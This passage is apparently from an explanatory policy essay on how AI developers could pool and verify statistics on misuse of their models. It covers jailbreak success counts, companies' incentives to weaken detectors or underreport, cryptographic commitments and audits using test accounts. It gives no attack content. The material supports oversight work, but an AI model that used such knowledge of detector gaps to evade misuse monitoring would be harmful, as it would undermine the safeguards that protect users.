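| Find an attacker on another service | No | Threat indicators, such as internet addresses and account names |
| Explain an incident | No | The logs and an account of what staff and software did |

Even the first task can go wrong with a single company's data. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to carry them out. That ratio may be too high, because scammers have a reason to hide what they are doing, while people who want help spotting a scam usually say so. If the estimate counted every request for help but only half of the scammers' use, the true ratio would be at most 1.5.

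Comparing safeguards by the number of flags would be misleading because offenders can choose the service that is easiest to misuse. Developers could instead run the same 300 jailbreak attempts against each system and pool the number that succeed. They would need the successful prompts to fix the weakness, but those are more dangerous to share than the count. *When it comes to AI incidents* explains that security teams can publicise a vulnerability that attackers already know, but should keep a little-known one secret until developers have fixed it.

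Neither the statistics nor the logs reliably measure the harm misuse causes. OpenAI's evidence on the romance scam came mainly from what the scammers typed. It suggested they were making thousands of dollars a day, but the company could not verify this. Measuring the losses would require data from banks, police or victims.

### Figures that nobody else sees

A developer with a good detector has a reason to withhold its results from a comparison. If developer F catches twice as many misusers as developer G because its detector is better, F appears to have twice the problem. G could look even safer by switching off part of its detector, and the figures it reported would still be accurate.

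The pool could reduce this incentive by publishing only combined totals, although members would then have no public reward for improving. It could instead publish each company's sensitivity beside its count, so readers could see that F finds more because it misses less. That would be fairer to F but show offenders that G is the easier target. Outside ratings could help by giving credit for disclosure rather than low numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), for example, lists published figures on banned accounts, appeals and reports of child abuse material as part of a company's record on incident reporting.

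A developer can detect misuse honestly and still report a false figure, which secure aggregation would hide. An inexpensive safeguard is to have each developer commit to its figures. Before the calculation, the developer combines its count with a long random number and sends the coordinator a cryptographic fingerprint of the two. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the count, but it prevents the developer from later claiming to have entered a different one. The protocol must also prove that the developer used the committed figure in the calculation. An auditor could then ask to see the count and compare it with the developer's records. This audit would require the developer to keep those records and disclose the figure to at least one outsider.

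This check would catch G if G found 40 offenders and reported 20, but not if G had deliberately stopped looking. To measure how many offenders G missed, the auditor would have to review a random sample of unflagged accounts, including the private conversations of innocent users.

Alternatively, the auditor could open test accounts, break the rules in agreed ways and see how many the developer flags. If F's sensitivity is 80%, it should flag about 40 of 50 test accounts, and fewer than 34 would be a reason to investigate. The test would check both the detector and the reported count without exposing any real user's conversations. But the developer's investigators could not be told which accounts were tests, and the auditor would learn which kinds of misuse each company fails to catch.
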